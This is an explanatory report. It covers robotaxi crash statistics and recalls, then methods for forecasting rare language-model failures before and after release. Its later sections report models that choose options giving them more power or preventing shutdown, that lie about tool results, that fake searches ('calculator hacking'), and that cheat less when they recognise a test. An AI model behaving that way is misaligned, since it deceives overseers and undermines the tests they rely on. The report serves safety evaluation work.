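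Other choices in the comparison favor Waymo. The benchmark includes drunk, exhausted and texting drivers, so beating it does not show that the cars outperform a sober, attentive person. Waymo says nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Robotaxis also travel empty between customers, when there is no one inside to injure. But this cannot explain most of the gap in injuries, because the gap is just as large for crashes that inflate airbags, which inflate in empty cars too.

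Quartz also reports calls for more independent evaluations, since much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. The methods have passed peer review, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. But outsiders depend on Waymo for the crash reports, which federal rules require it to file.

The published comparison does not account for fault. For example, The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's account of a June 2026 collision in which a speeding SUV hit a robotaxi waiting at a red light in Scottsdale. The SUV's driver suffered serious injuries. Insurance claims come somewhat closer to measuring responsibility. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers.

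At least two people died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in 2025. In January a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of cars at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. In September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian, and another driver then ran over the motorcyclist and fled. Neither Waymo seems to have been at fault.

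Even if there were no other deaths by June 2026, two deaths in 271 million miles would prove little, because human drivers would have had about three over that distance at the 2013 national rate. With two deaths, Waymo would need the 578 million miles mentioned above to show that it is no worse than human drivers. The company agrees that it has driven too little to compare deaths.

### Why each update is partly a new system

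Waymo's total combines miles from many versions of its software. Suppose a developer's earlier versions drove 200 million miles without a death and the current one has driven 10 million. If the latest update changed nothing that affects deadly crashes, the developer can count all 210 million miles, and the upper limit on the death rate is about 1.4 per 100 million miles. If none of the earlier miles count, the limit is 30, more than 27 times the human rate. The correct limit is somewhere between the two, depending on how much of the earlier record still applies, which can't be determined from mileage alone.

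An engineer can often argue that a new door handle won't affect a car's brakes, but it is harder to argue that a change to learned software will affect only one behaviour. Retraining a system to recognise traffic cones may also alter how it responds to a stopped bus, just as separate changes to GPT-4o that looked harmless combined to produce flattery. Zhao and colleagues point out that a developer whose car kills somebody has to redesign it, and that the redesign may make the data on deaths obsolete.

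Waymo defends its pooling by arguing that smaller samples would have less statistical power and that researchers routinely group different manufacturers' products when studying features like automatic braking. It also notes that recent miles make up most of the total, and that every new release must pass its own safety review. These points are reasonable for common injuries. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. Human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over that distance, so Waymo would probably notice within months if a bad update made its cars as dangerous as people. For deaths, 50 million miles without one give an upper limit of 6 per 100 million miles, which is too high to be reassuring. Neither calculation is much help in detecting a fault that appears only in one uncommon situation.

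### School buses, closed lanes and floods

Drivers in the United States have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, reports emerged that Waymo's cars had slowed or stopped for such buses and then driven past them. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, one of them while a pupil was crossing the street, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

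Waymo finished installing a software fix in mid-November and filed a recall in December covering more than 3,000 vehicles. A robotaxi recall can mean just a software update. But Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a formal query in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the update.

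The higher count of incidents after the fix does not show that the rate rose, because the period after the fix was much longer than the few months before it, the fleet was growing, and schools had begun to watch for violations. The fix may have helped without being sufficient. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the regulator has concealed the total number of incidents, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

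Waymo had similar problems on freeways in April and May 2026, when its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones in Arizona and California. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who wrote that the car "blasted through cones" and then sped away from the police. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. After a software update, it prepared to return to the Bay Area's freeways at the end of July.

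The fault then recurred. Recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one episode, three robotaxis entered the same closure near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, although it did not yet have a permanent repair.

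On the same day, Waymo filed a second recall, for cars that did not respond properly to officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to it, in which a robotaxi had been following an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November. Earlier in the year, it had also issued a recall over flooded roads. Rivers likens the interim remedy for flooded roads to the one for freeways, where Waymo restricts where its cars may go until it trusts the software there.

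Most of these faults barely affect Waymo's crash figures. The company reported no collisions in its school-bus filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, and none in the freeway incidents of October and November. Its benchmark also excludes freeways. A car could pass a stopped school bus every week without affecting its injury record until it hit a child.

### The San Francisco blackout and correlated failure

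On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car first sends a request to remote staff to confirm what it should do. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers while traffic built up around them. The company eventually paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and returned them to its depots in groups.

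That day, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out, so the software could usually handle them. Its problem was correlated failure, in which failures tend to happen together because they share a cause.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each has a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute. If the cars need help independently of one another, about ten will call each minute. If each call takes one minute, a staff of 30 will be overwhelmed less than once in ten years. But if a blackout raises every car's chance to 20%, about 200 calls will arrive in the first minute. Staff will answer 30, leaving 170 cars waiting. Some of those cars will block others, which will then need help too. If this happens for an hour every few years, the fleet's average rate of calls barely changes, so a manager who planned staffing from the average would have no warning.

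Human drivers can also fail together, as when a road ices over. But they differ in skill and temperament, and most get through a dead traffic light without calling anyone. Robotaxis in one fleet run nearly identical software and rely on the same remote staff and mobile networks. If one car hesitates at a certain kind of junction, hundreds of others probably will too. Butler and Finelli's objection to backup programs applies more strongly here, because the cars do not run separately written software.

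A long mileage record is also less informative than it looks because the miles are correlated. A city's robotaxis may cover a million miles in a quiet week without giving their operator any experience of a large blackout. The 7,000 junctions came from a single event, so they amount to one test of whether remote staff can handle a citywide power cut. Waymo's confirmation procedure had worked in earlier, smaller outages.

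The company had introduced that procedure as a sensible precaution when it had few cars. It kept the procedure unchanged as the fleet grew, and this eventually helped to block the streets. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but a car that sends fewer requests also has fewer chances to have a mistake corrected.

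Outsiders had foreseen something like this. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that he and a colleague had called for emergency plans that account for lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. He adds that a federal advisory committee recommended scenario planning in late 2024. Smith also observed robotaxis blocking one another, which remote staff may find hard to fix if they treat each car separately. If the power cut had also taken down the mobile networks, the staff could not have helped at all.

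Smith wants Waymo to be more open about what went wrong, including what it doesn't yet know, and about when it has put each fix in place. In its account of the blackout, the company did not say how many cars stopped or for how long. Its crash comparison also leaves out such delays. It covers only collisions in which another road user or object touches the Waymo, so it would not include an ambulance stuck behind a row of stopped robotaxis.

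### Whether releasing the cars early was right

The case for Waymo's gradual release is that waiting also hurts people. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 841 more crashes with injuries over the same 271 million miles, including 55 involving serious injury or death. If Waymo had waited for proof about deaths, people would have driven those miles instead. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled this choice and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

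The estimate of 841 depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled. A ride taken instead of a bus does not replace a car trip, and cheap robotaxis may lead people to make trips they would not otherwise have made. Even so, with an injury-crash rate 82% lower, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replace before the number of injury crashes rose.

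The case against is that the average reveals little about particular faults, some of which could have done serious harm. On a freeway, a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may reach a road crew at 65 miles an hour. Nobody was hurt in the reported freeway incidents, but a dozen or two harmless mistakes are weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. Unlike passengers, who can refuse a robotaxi, the road workers and schoolchildren at risk had not chosen to take part. Smith adds that police and firefighters in cities like San Francisco in effect subsidise the industry with their time.

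Both arguments can be right, because they concern different decisions. The evidence for letting the cars drive on city streets is strong, and a general ban over school buses would probably have caused more injuries than it prevented. The return to freeways in July 2026 is harder to defend, because Waymo already knew about the fault there and suspending freeway rides a little longer would have given up much less than suspending the whole service. The November suspension shows an advantage of expanding in stages, because Waymo could take its cars off freeways within days and keep them running in the cities.

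For a known fault, developers can also count encounters with the hazard, which is more useful than counting miles. To show that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closed lane in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 varied closures without an error, by the rule of three. It could collect many of those on test tracks, in simulation and on freeways with an operator at the wheel. California's conditions for lifting the ban also focus on specific hazards. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the state wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that it has set no deadline.

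## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Waymo can count closed lanes because it knows that its cars mishandle them. A chatbot's developer may finish testing without seeing any failures, and by the rule of three, thousands of failures in daily use are still possible even after a long test without one. A language model picks its words partly at random, however, so the same request might produce a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. Testers can therefore measure how likely each request is to cause a failure, and use the likeliest ones to forecast failures across many more requests.

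Jones, Tong and colleagues turned this idea into a method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Anthropic's summary for general readers, which has the same title, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using those readings to work out how cold the water is further down.

### From a thousand inputs to a million

The testers start with a sample of inputs from the same source as the inputs they expect in use. For each one, they estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that a single answer to that input shows the unwanted behaviour. They can do this by generating many answers and counting the bad ones. If they only care about one harmful sentence, they can calculate p directly by multiplying the probabilities the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the sentence.

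They then turn p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A higher score means a riskier input. The score can take any value, so it is easier to extend along a straight line than a probability, which cannot exceed 1.

Next, the testers keep the ten inputs with the highest scores. For each of these they work out the survival probability S, which is the share of all tested inputs that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 inputs, S is 1/1,000 for the riskiest input and 10/1,000 for the tenth riskiest. The testers fit a straight line to the logarithm of S:

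ln S = aψ + b.

Finally, they extend the line to estimate the score of the riskiest of n inputs. That input should be roughly a one-in-n input, so they set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. They then undo the two logarithms to turn the score back into a probability.

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 inputs has a p of 0.1%, and the tenth riskiest has a p of 0.01%, which is about what the riskiest of only 100 inputs would have. As the number of inputs grows tenfold, −ln p shrinks from 9.21 to 6.91, or by a quarter. If the line is straight, it will shrink by another quarter with every further tenfold increase:

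| Number of inputs | −ln p of the riskiest input | p of the riskiest input |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5% |

A cruder forecast would multiply p itself by ten for each tenfold increase in inputs. It would reach 100% at a million inputs and an impossible 1,000% at ten million.

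If p is 5%, someone who sends the riskiest input about 14 times will more likely than not get the harmful answer. Less risky inputs matter too, because there are so many of them. If each of the million inputs received one answer, the riskiest 1% would together produce about five failures, even though hardly any of them have a p above 5%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk separately, along with the share of inputs whose p exceeds a chosen threshold.

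### Why the line might be straight

Extreme value theory is the statistics of maxima. Engineers use it to estimate the worst flood in 500 years from a few decades of river records. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest value in a large sample approaches one of only three shapes, whatever the distribution of the individual values.

Jones and colleagues assume the shape called the Gumbel distribution. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and spread β, the probability of exceeding x is

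S = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β).

When x is large, ε is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is then almost equal to ε. Taking logarithms gives

ln S ≈ −(x − μ)/β,

which is a straight line with slope −1/β. The highest individual scores have the same kind of tail, because a very large sample is just many smaller samples, each with its own maximum.

An analogy with training suggests a Gumbel shape. When developers train a language model with more computing power, the logarithm of its average error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power. That error is itself a −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct text. Trying more inputs and keeping the riskiest is, like training, a kind of search, so Jones and colleagues guessed that it would follow a similar pattern.

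The theorem does not guarantee that the line is straight where the testers fit it. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that the maxima of an ordinary bell curve also approach a Gumbel shape, but the logarithm of its survival probability keeps bending downwards. A straight line fitted to a short stretch of that logarithm will overestimate the risk further out, while a line fitted to a distribution with heavier tails will underestimate it.

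### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. These models are now several generations old. The researchers had another model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. From samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests, they forecast the p of the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

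The forecasts had a mean error of 1.7 on a base-ten logarithmic scale, which is a factor of about 50. A simpler baseline, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had a mean error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250.

A typical forecast had a smaller error than the mean, since 72% came within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. But some of the true probabilities were far below one in a trillion, where even a huge error makes no practical difference.

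Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten, and Anthropic repeats this number in its summary. The 86% covers only forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, while the 72% also includes forecasts from much smaller samples. Accuracy improved with sample size, so a developer with only 100 test inputs would probably do worse than 72%.

Encouragingly, the line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. The baseline did especially badly at predicting what share of requests would exceed a given p. As the sample grew from 100 requests to 1,000, its mean logarithmic error on this task rose from 3.31 to 4.04, while the line's fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.76. The baseline presumably got worse because most of the extra requests were harmless, so they improved its fit in the middle of the distribution rather than at the dangerous end.

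Most of these tests used the probability of one sentence, or of a key word in it. This takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each request and searched them for a telltale word. The mean logarithmic error for the riskiest request was only 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. But the probabilities were also much larger than in the other tests, which leaves less room for big errors on this scale.

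They also tested misaligned actions by asking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between two options, one of which would, for example, give the model more power or prevent people from switching it off. The system prompts assigned the model different jobs and personalities. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline, and Anthropic's summary highlights this comparison. But a developer most needs a forecast when no tested prompt has yet made the model prefer the bad option. In those cases, the average errors were closer, at 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline.

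The forecasts covered at most about a thousandfold increase in the number of inputs. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of inputs too, but they did not have the resources to check.

### When the forecast is too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out why the forecasts tend to be too high. Even if the true line is straight, the ten highest scores will scatter around it by chance, which tends to make the fitted line too flat. A flatter line reaches any given survival probability at a higher score. In the example above, the true p of the riskiest of 100,000 inputs is 2%, but by their figures a forecast from 1,000 inputs with the average error would put it at about 5%. A developer deciding on a release would usually rather overestimate the risk than underestimate it, though an overestimate could delay a harmless model.

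But the forecast can be much too low when the test misses a whole kind of failure. Suppose a chatbot's safeguards barely work in one language, and one request in 10,000 is in that language. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a million requests after deployment will contain about 100. If the test contains none, the ten highest scores all come from requests in other languages, and the line fitted to those scores doesn't account for the language where the safeguards barely work.

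In general, if a share ε of inputs belongs to the dangerous kind, the probability that a test of m inputs misses it and a deployment of N inputs includes it is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid to reach a goal. Most grids were harmless, but about 0.15% were full of traps. With 96 grids in the test and 1,920 in the deployment, the formula gives an 82% chance that grids full of traps appear only in the deployment.

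Fitting a different curve would not help, because the test data contain no evidence of the missing failures. A larger test would help, but one or two examples in the rare language would not correct a line fitted to the ten highest scores. For that language to supply all ten, the test would need well over 100,000 requests. Deliberately adding requests in the language would take less effort, but testers would first have to think of including it.

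Schwarzer and Niekum tried changing the model instead, by training it so that its failures would follow a straight line. At first this often made models more predictable by making them riskier, so the researchers blocked any training step that would raise the risk of an input. In a game where a small language model had to keep a password secret, the training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. In a brief trial with a larger model, the error fell only by a factor of about 1.4, partly because the forecasts for that model were already better.

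In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) suspect that the straight line may reflect the mix of requests in a collection more than the model's behaviour. If so, a developer cannot fit a line to one collection and apply it to another.

### Looking where failures are likelier

Any forecast of this kind depends on good estimates of p, and measuring a small probability takes many samples. If a request causes a failure once in 10,000 answers, a tester who generates 500 answers will probably see none.

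Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much a single answer can hide. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around safeguards, to five open-weight models. First they took one answer per request, with the model always choosing its likeliest next token. Then they generated 10,000 answers per request with the usual randomness, and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

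| Model | Harmful in one answer | Harmful at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another AI model judged the answers, and with so many answers, even rare errors by the judge can distort the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge made fewer such errors than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of the answers counted as harmful in the table may still be false alarms.

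Testers can use importance sampling to measure the probability of a rare failure with fewer answers. They make an altered version of the model that fails more often, sample answers from it, and then correct for the alteration. For example, a model might give a harmful answer to some request once in 10,000 times, as a poem 2 times in 100,000 and as a list 8 times in 100,000. The altered version gives the poem 10% of the time and the list 40%. Both are now 5,000 times as likely, so the testers count each one as 1/5,000 of a failure. In 500 answers they will see about 250 harmful ones, which count as 0.05 of a failure in total. Dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000.

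The testers calculate a correction for each answer by dividing its probability under the original model by its probability under the altered one. Angell and colleagues made their altered versions by shifting the models' internal activity towards unsafe answers. They matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

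Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained the altered version to produce the rare event, while penalising it for straying too far from the original. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation used in training. Direct sampling takes more computation as failures become rarer, so any method that avoids this looks better on rarer events, and the result doesn't show that this method is 40 times better than that of Angell and colleagues. Yang and colleagues also used small models and simple events, such as the appearance of a particular token, because they needed to know the true probabilities to check their estimates.

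Their main warning concerns altered versions that fail in the wrong way. Suppose the altered model in the example gives the poem half the time but the list only once in 100,000 answers. The poem is now 25,000 times as likely as before, so each poem counts as 1/25,000 of a failure, and 250 poems count as 0.01. The testers would estimate a rate of 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true one. In about one in 200 such tests, a list would turn up, count as eight failures and push the estimate to 160 times the true rate. The average over many tests would still be correct, but almost every test would give too low a number, and its data would look steady.

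Importance sampling can miss a kind of failure even when the testers have the right input. Schwarzer and Niekum note that the altered version has to cover every way of failing, but the testers are often still trying to find out what those ways are. They also note that the method requires many failures during testing. This is a minor problem if the failures are only text, but a serious one if an agent with access to real systems causes them.

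Some methods don't require altering the model. To find hard-to-read passages from a model trained on children's stories, Dorman and colleagues repeatedly cut a story at a random point and had the model write a new ending. They were more likely to keep the new version if it was harder to read, and corrected for this preference afterwards. Many of the extreme texts were nonsense in which the model repeated one syllable dozens of times. But when Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events with known probabilities, they found none rarer than about one in 100,000. They think that rewriting part of a text seldom leads from one kind of failure to an unrelated one. Their result casts some doubt on Dorman and colleagues' smallest probability estimates, which are too low to check by direct sampling.

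Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also sample only from the original model. They start many answers, pause them after a few words and spend more effort on those that seem likely to fail. If 2 of 100 unfinished answers look suspicious, the testers might continue a total of 50 copies of those two and only 50 of the other 98. Each suspicious copy then counts as 2/50, or 0.04, of an answer. If five of these copies end in failure and no other answer does, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.04 / 100, or 0.2%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the testers sort the answers. But poor sorting makes the estimate noisier, so the method saves little effort if failures give no early sign.

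Pernice and Aranguri blended Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, with a version altered to stop refusing requests, and measured how often various blends complied with harmful requests. The logarithm of the rate fell roughly in a straight line as the blend approached the original model, so they extended the line to forecast the original's rate. Their method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than direct sampling to identify which requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts, and it also did better than importance sampling. These results show that the method ranks requests well, but its probability estimates could still be inaccurate.

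Such measurements could replace the single sentences that Jones and colleagues mostly relied on. Angell and colleagues tried this with 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests. They estimated p for every rewording, then used the estimates from 30% of them to predict the highest risks among the rest, with good results. But they extrapolated only about twofold, and because they split the rewordings at random, both groups probably contained versions of the same request.

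### Inputs and people outside the sample

Jones and colleagues assume that the test inputs and the inputs a system receives after release come from the same source. Developers can make this more plausible by testing on recent real conversations, which also help them estimate more common kinds of misbehaviour. But people find new uses for a system after its release. For example, a sample of ChatGPT conversations taken before many users asked it for deeply personal advice would have contained few of the inputs that later worried OpenAI's critics.

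Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, using the riskiest inputs seen so far as a warning signal. A developer could then notice a gradual change in what people ask. But a new kind of input can't affect the forecast until it arrives, which is too late if the first failure is the one that matters.

People who want a harmful answer are a harder problem, because they do not choose their requests at random. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, the riskiest rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from five in a trillion to 0.15%. This cut the average number of attempts needed from about 200 billion to about 670. A determined attacker can also learn from each refusal, improve the most promising attempt and publish what works. Thousands of people may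 then send an input that the developer had expected to see once in a million requests.

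## Replaying real conversations before a model is released

A company that already runs a popular chatbot can use its large store of real requests to test a new model before release. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues tested it on the GPT-5 series, and OpenAI published the results in June 2026. The method resembles shadow deployment, except that the requests are weeks or months old. It is meant for faults common enough to count directly, so it complements the extrapolation to rarer failures described above.

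### How the replay works

Testers first draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation through the chosen message and delete everything after it. Suppose someone discussed a tax form with GPT-5.2 for three messages and then asked how much they owed. The testers keep everything through that question and delete GPT-5.2's answer.

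In the second step, the unreleased model writes a new reply under conditions as close as possible to the real product. It writes only one reply per conversation because longer exchanges did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

Third, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the testers' list, and the testers add any it finds. Fourth, the testers finalise the grading instructions for each kind, and another AI model grades every reply. If 30 of 100,000 replies show a certain kind of misbehaviour, its forecast rate is 30 per 100,000.

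In the last step, after the release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model. The results show whether the list left out an important fault, whether each known fault became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were. They can show that a forecast of 30 per 100,000 was wrong, whereas later events can hardly contradict the scores that most safety tests produce.

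But this check compares the forecast with the graders' verdicts, so it cannot reveal faults that graders miss both before and after release.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as promising to keep working in the background. The researchers used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour, then compared the forecasts with the rates in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from March 2026. They also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Altogether they used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

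The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, but replaced them in April after making the replay more realistic. By then people were already using GPT-5.4, though the researchers had not yet looked at the outcomes.

The simplest question for a release decision is whether a fault will become more or less common. Across the three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts from conversations that went wrong in the past, were right in 7 (54%). Among all the tracked faults that changed this much, including those the difficult prompts do not cover, the replay was right in 84% of cases.

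Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. None of the models had produced extremist content in response to these prompts, so the prompts could not show a change. The replay was right in all three cases, but it forecast such content in only about one reply in 100,000, so luck may have helped.

The predicted rates correlate strongly with the real ones, mostly because some faults are always common and others always rare. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4 alone, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, barely higher than the roughly 0.87 from reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

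Williams and colleagues had planned a stricter test, which was whether their forecasts would beat the guess that nothing would change. They did not. The forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 faults, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, meaning that a method with no advantage would do at least this well about two times in three). Six of the faults show how mixed the results were:

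| Fault, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools or their results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

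The replay correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. These two results almost cancel out in the overall score, which gives most weight to common faults.

Guessing that a fault's rate will stay the same is also hard to beat when the rate changes little. The replay came closer to the actual rate than that guess did for eight of the eleven faults whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only three of the other nine. This is somewhat reassuring because the big changes matter most, but a developer does not know before the release which rates will change that much.

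The replay compares a little more favourably with the difficult prompts. Its forecasts were closer for six of the nine faults that both methods covered, and its average score was better (p = 0.047). But Williams and colleagues made this comparison after correcting an error they found once they had seen the outcomes, so they do not treat it as confirmation. With the forecasts they registered before the release, p = 0.13, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

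The worst forecast concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The fault first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release. This is the best evidence that the third step works, but it involves only one fairly common fault, and the researchers ran the audit after the release. For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. A team that trusted this forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved, when it had become three times as common.

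The forecast error on emotional reliance is smaller but also worrying. The forecast was for a slight fall, but the real rate rose two and a half times, even though the graders were looking for emotional reliance. A replay might well have caught the flattery in the April 2025 update, which was obvious in single replies, if the audit or the graders had looked for it.

### Why the largest errors occurred

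A forecast can be wrong because people's requests have changed since the old conversations, or because the replay does not work like the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues later had GPT-5.4 answer requests from its own real conversations a second time. Because the model and the requests were the same as in real use, any difference in the rates beyond chance came from the replay itself.

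Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay and the product. If the replay had matched the product perfectly, the biggest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers mainly suspect that the differences arose because they generated the replies through different software from the one that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this.

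Tools are a more lasting difficulty. When a model searches the web or opens a file, its next words depend on what comes back, and by the time of the replay the page may have changed or the file may be gone. Some faults, such as misusing a browser, can hardly appear unless the replay imitates the tool realistically. Agents make this much harder because one task may involve hundreds of tool calls. Giving the unreleased model access to live systems would make the tools realistic, but the model could then leak data or damage something during the test.

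Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent. The second model was given the tools' responses from the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and read-only access to some network services. It could also look up past tool calls from other sessions.

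To measure how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had no such help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. Guessing would give 50%. But GPT-5.4 had also simulated the tools, and a judge may miss the same flaws as an imitator built on the same model. Better evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's own sessions, which produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. OpenAI then used the method to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave as its employees' coding agent, and found it more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

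### Models that recognise a test

Realism also matters because a model that recognises it is being tested (evaluation awareness) can behave differently, which makes good test results doubtful. A 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes some direct evidence from an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers damped the model's internal signals for fake or suspicious content, it said less often that it was being tested and misbehaved more.

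*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempted Claude Fable 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence announcing a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. This is one task from a few days' work, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

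Recognizing a test does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models acting as agents responded to things like warnings and restrictions. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results considerably, and misstating the test's purpose made them considerably worse. A model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would obey in real work. The sentence that peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the two findings conflict less than they first appear to.

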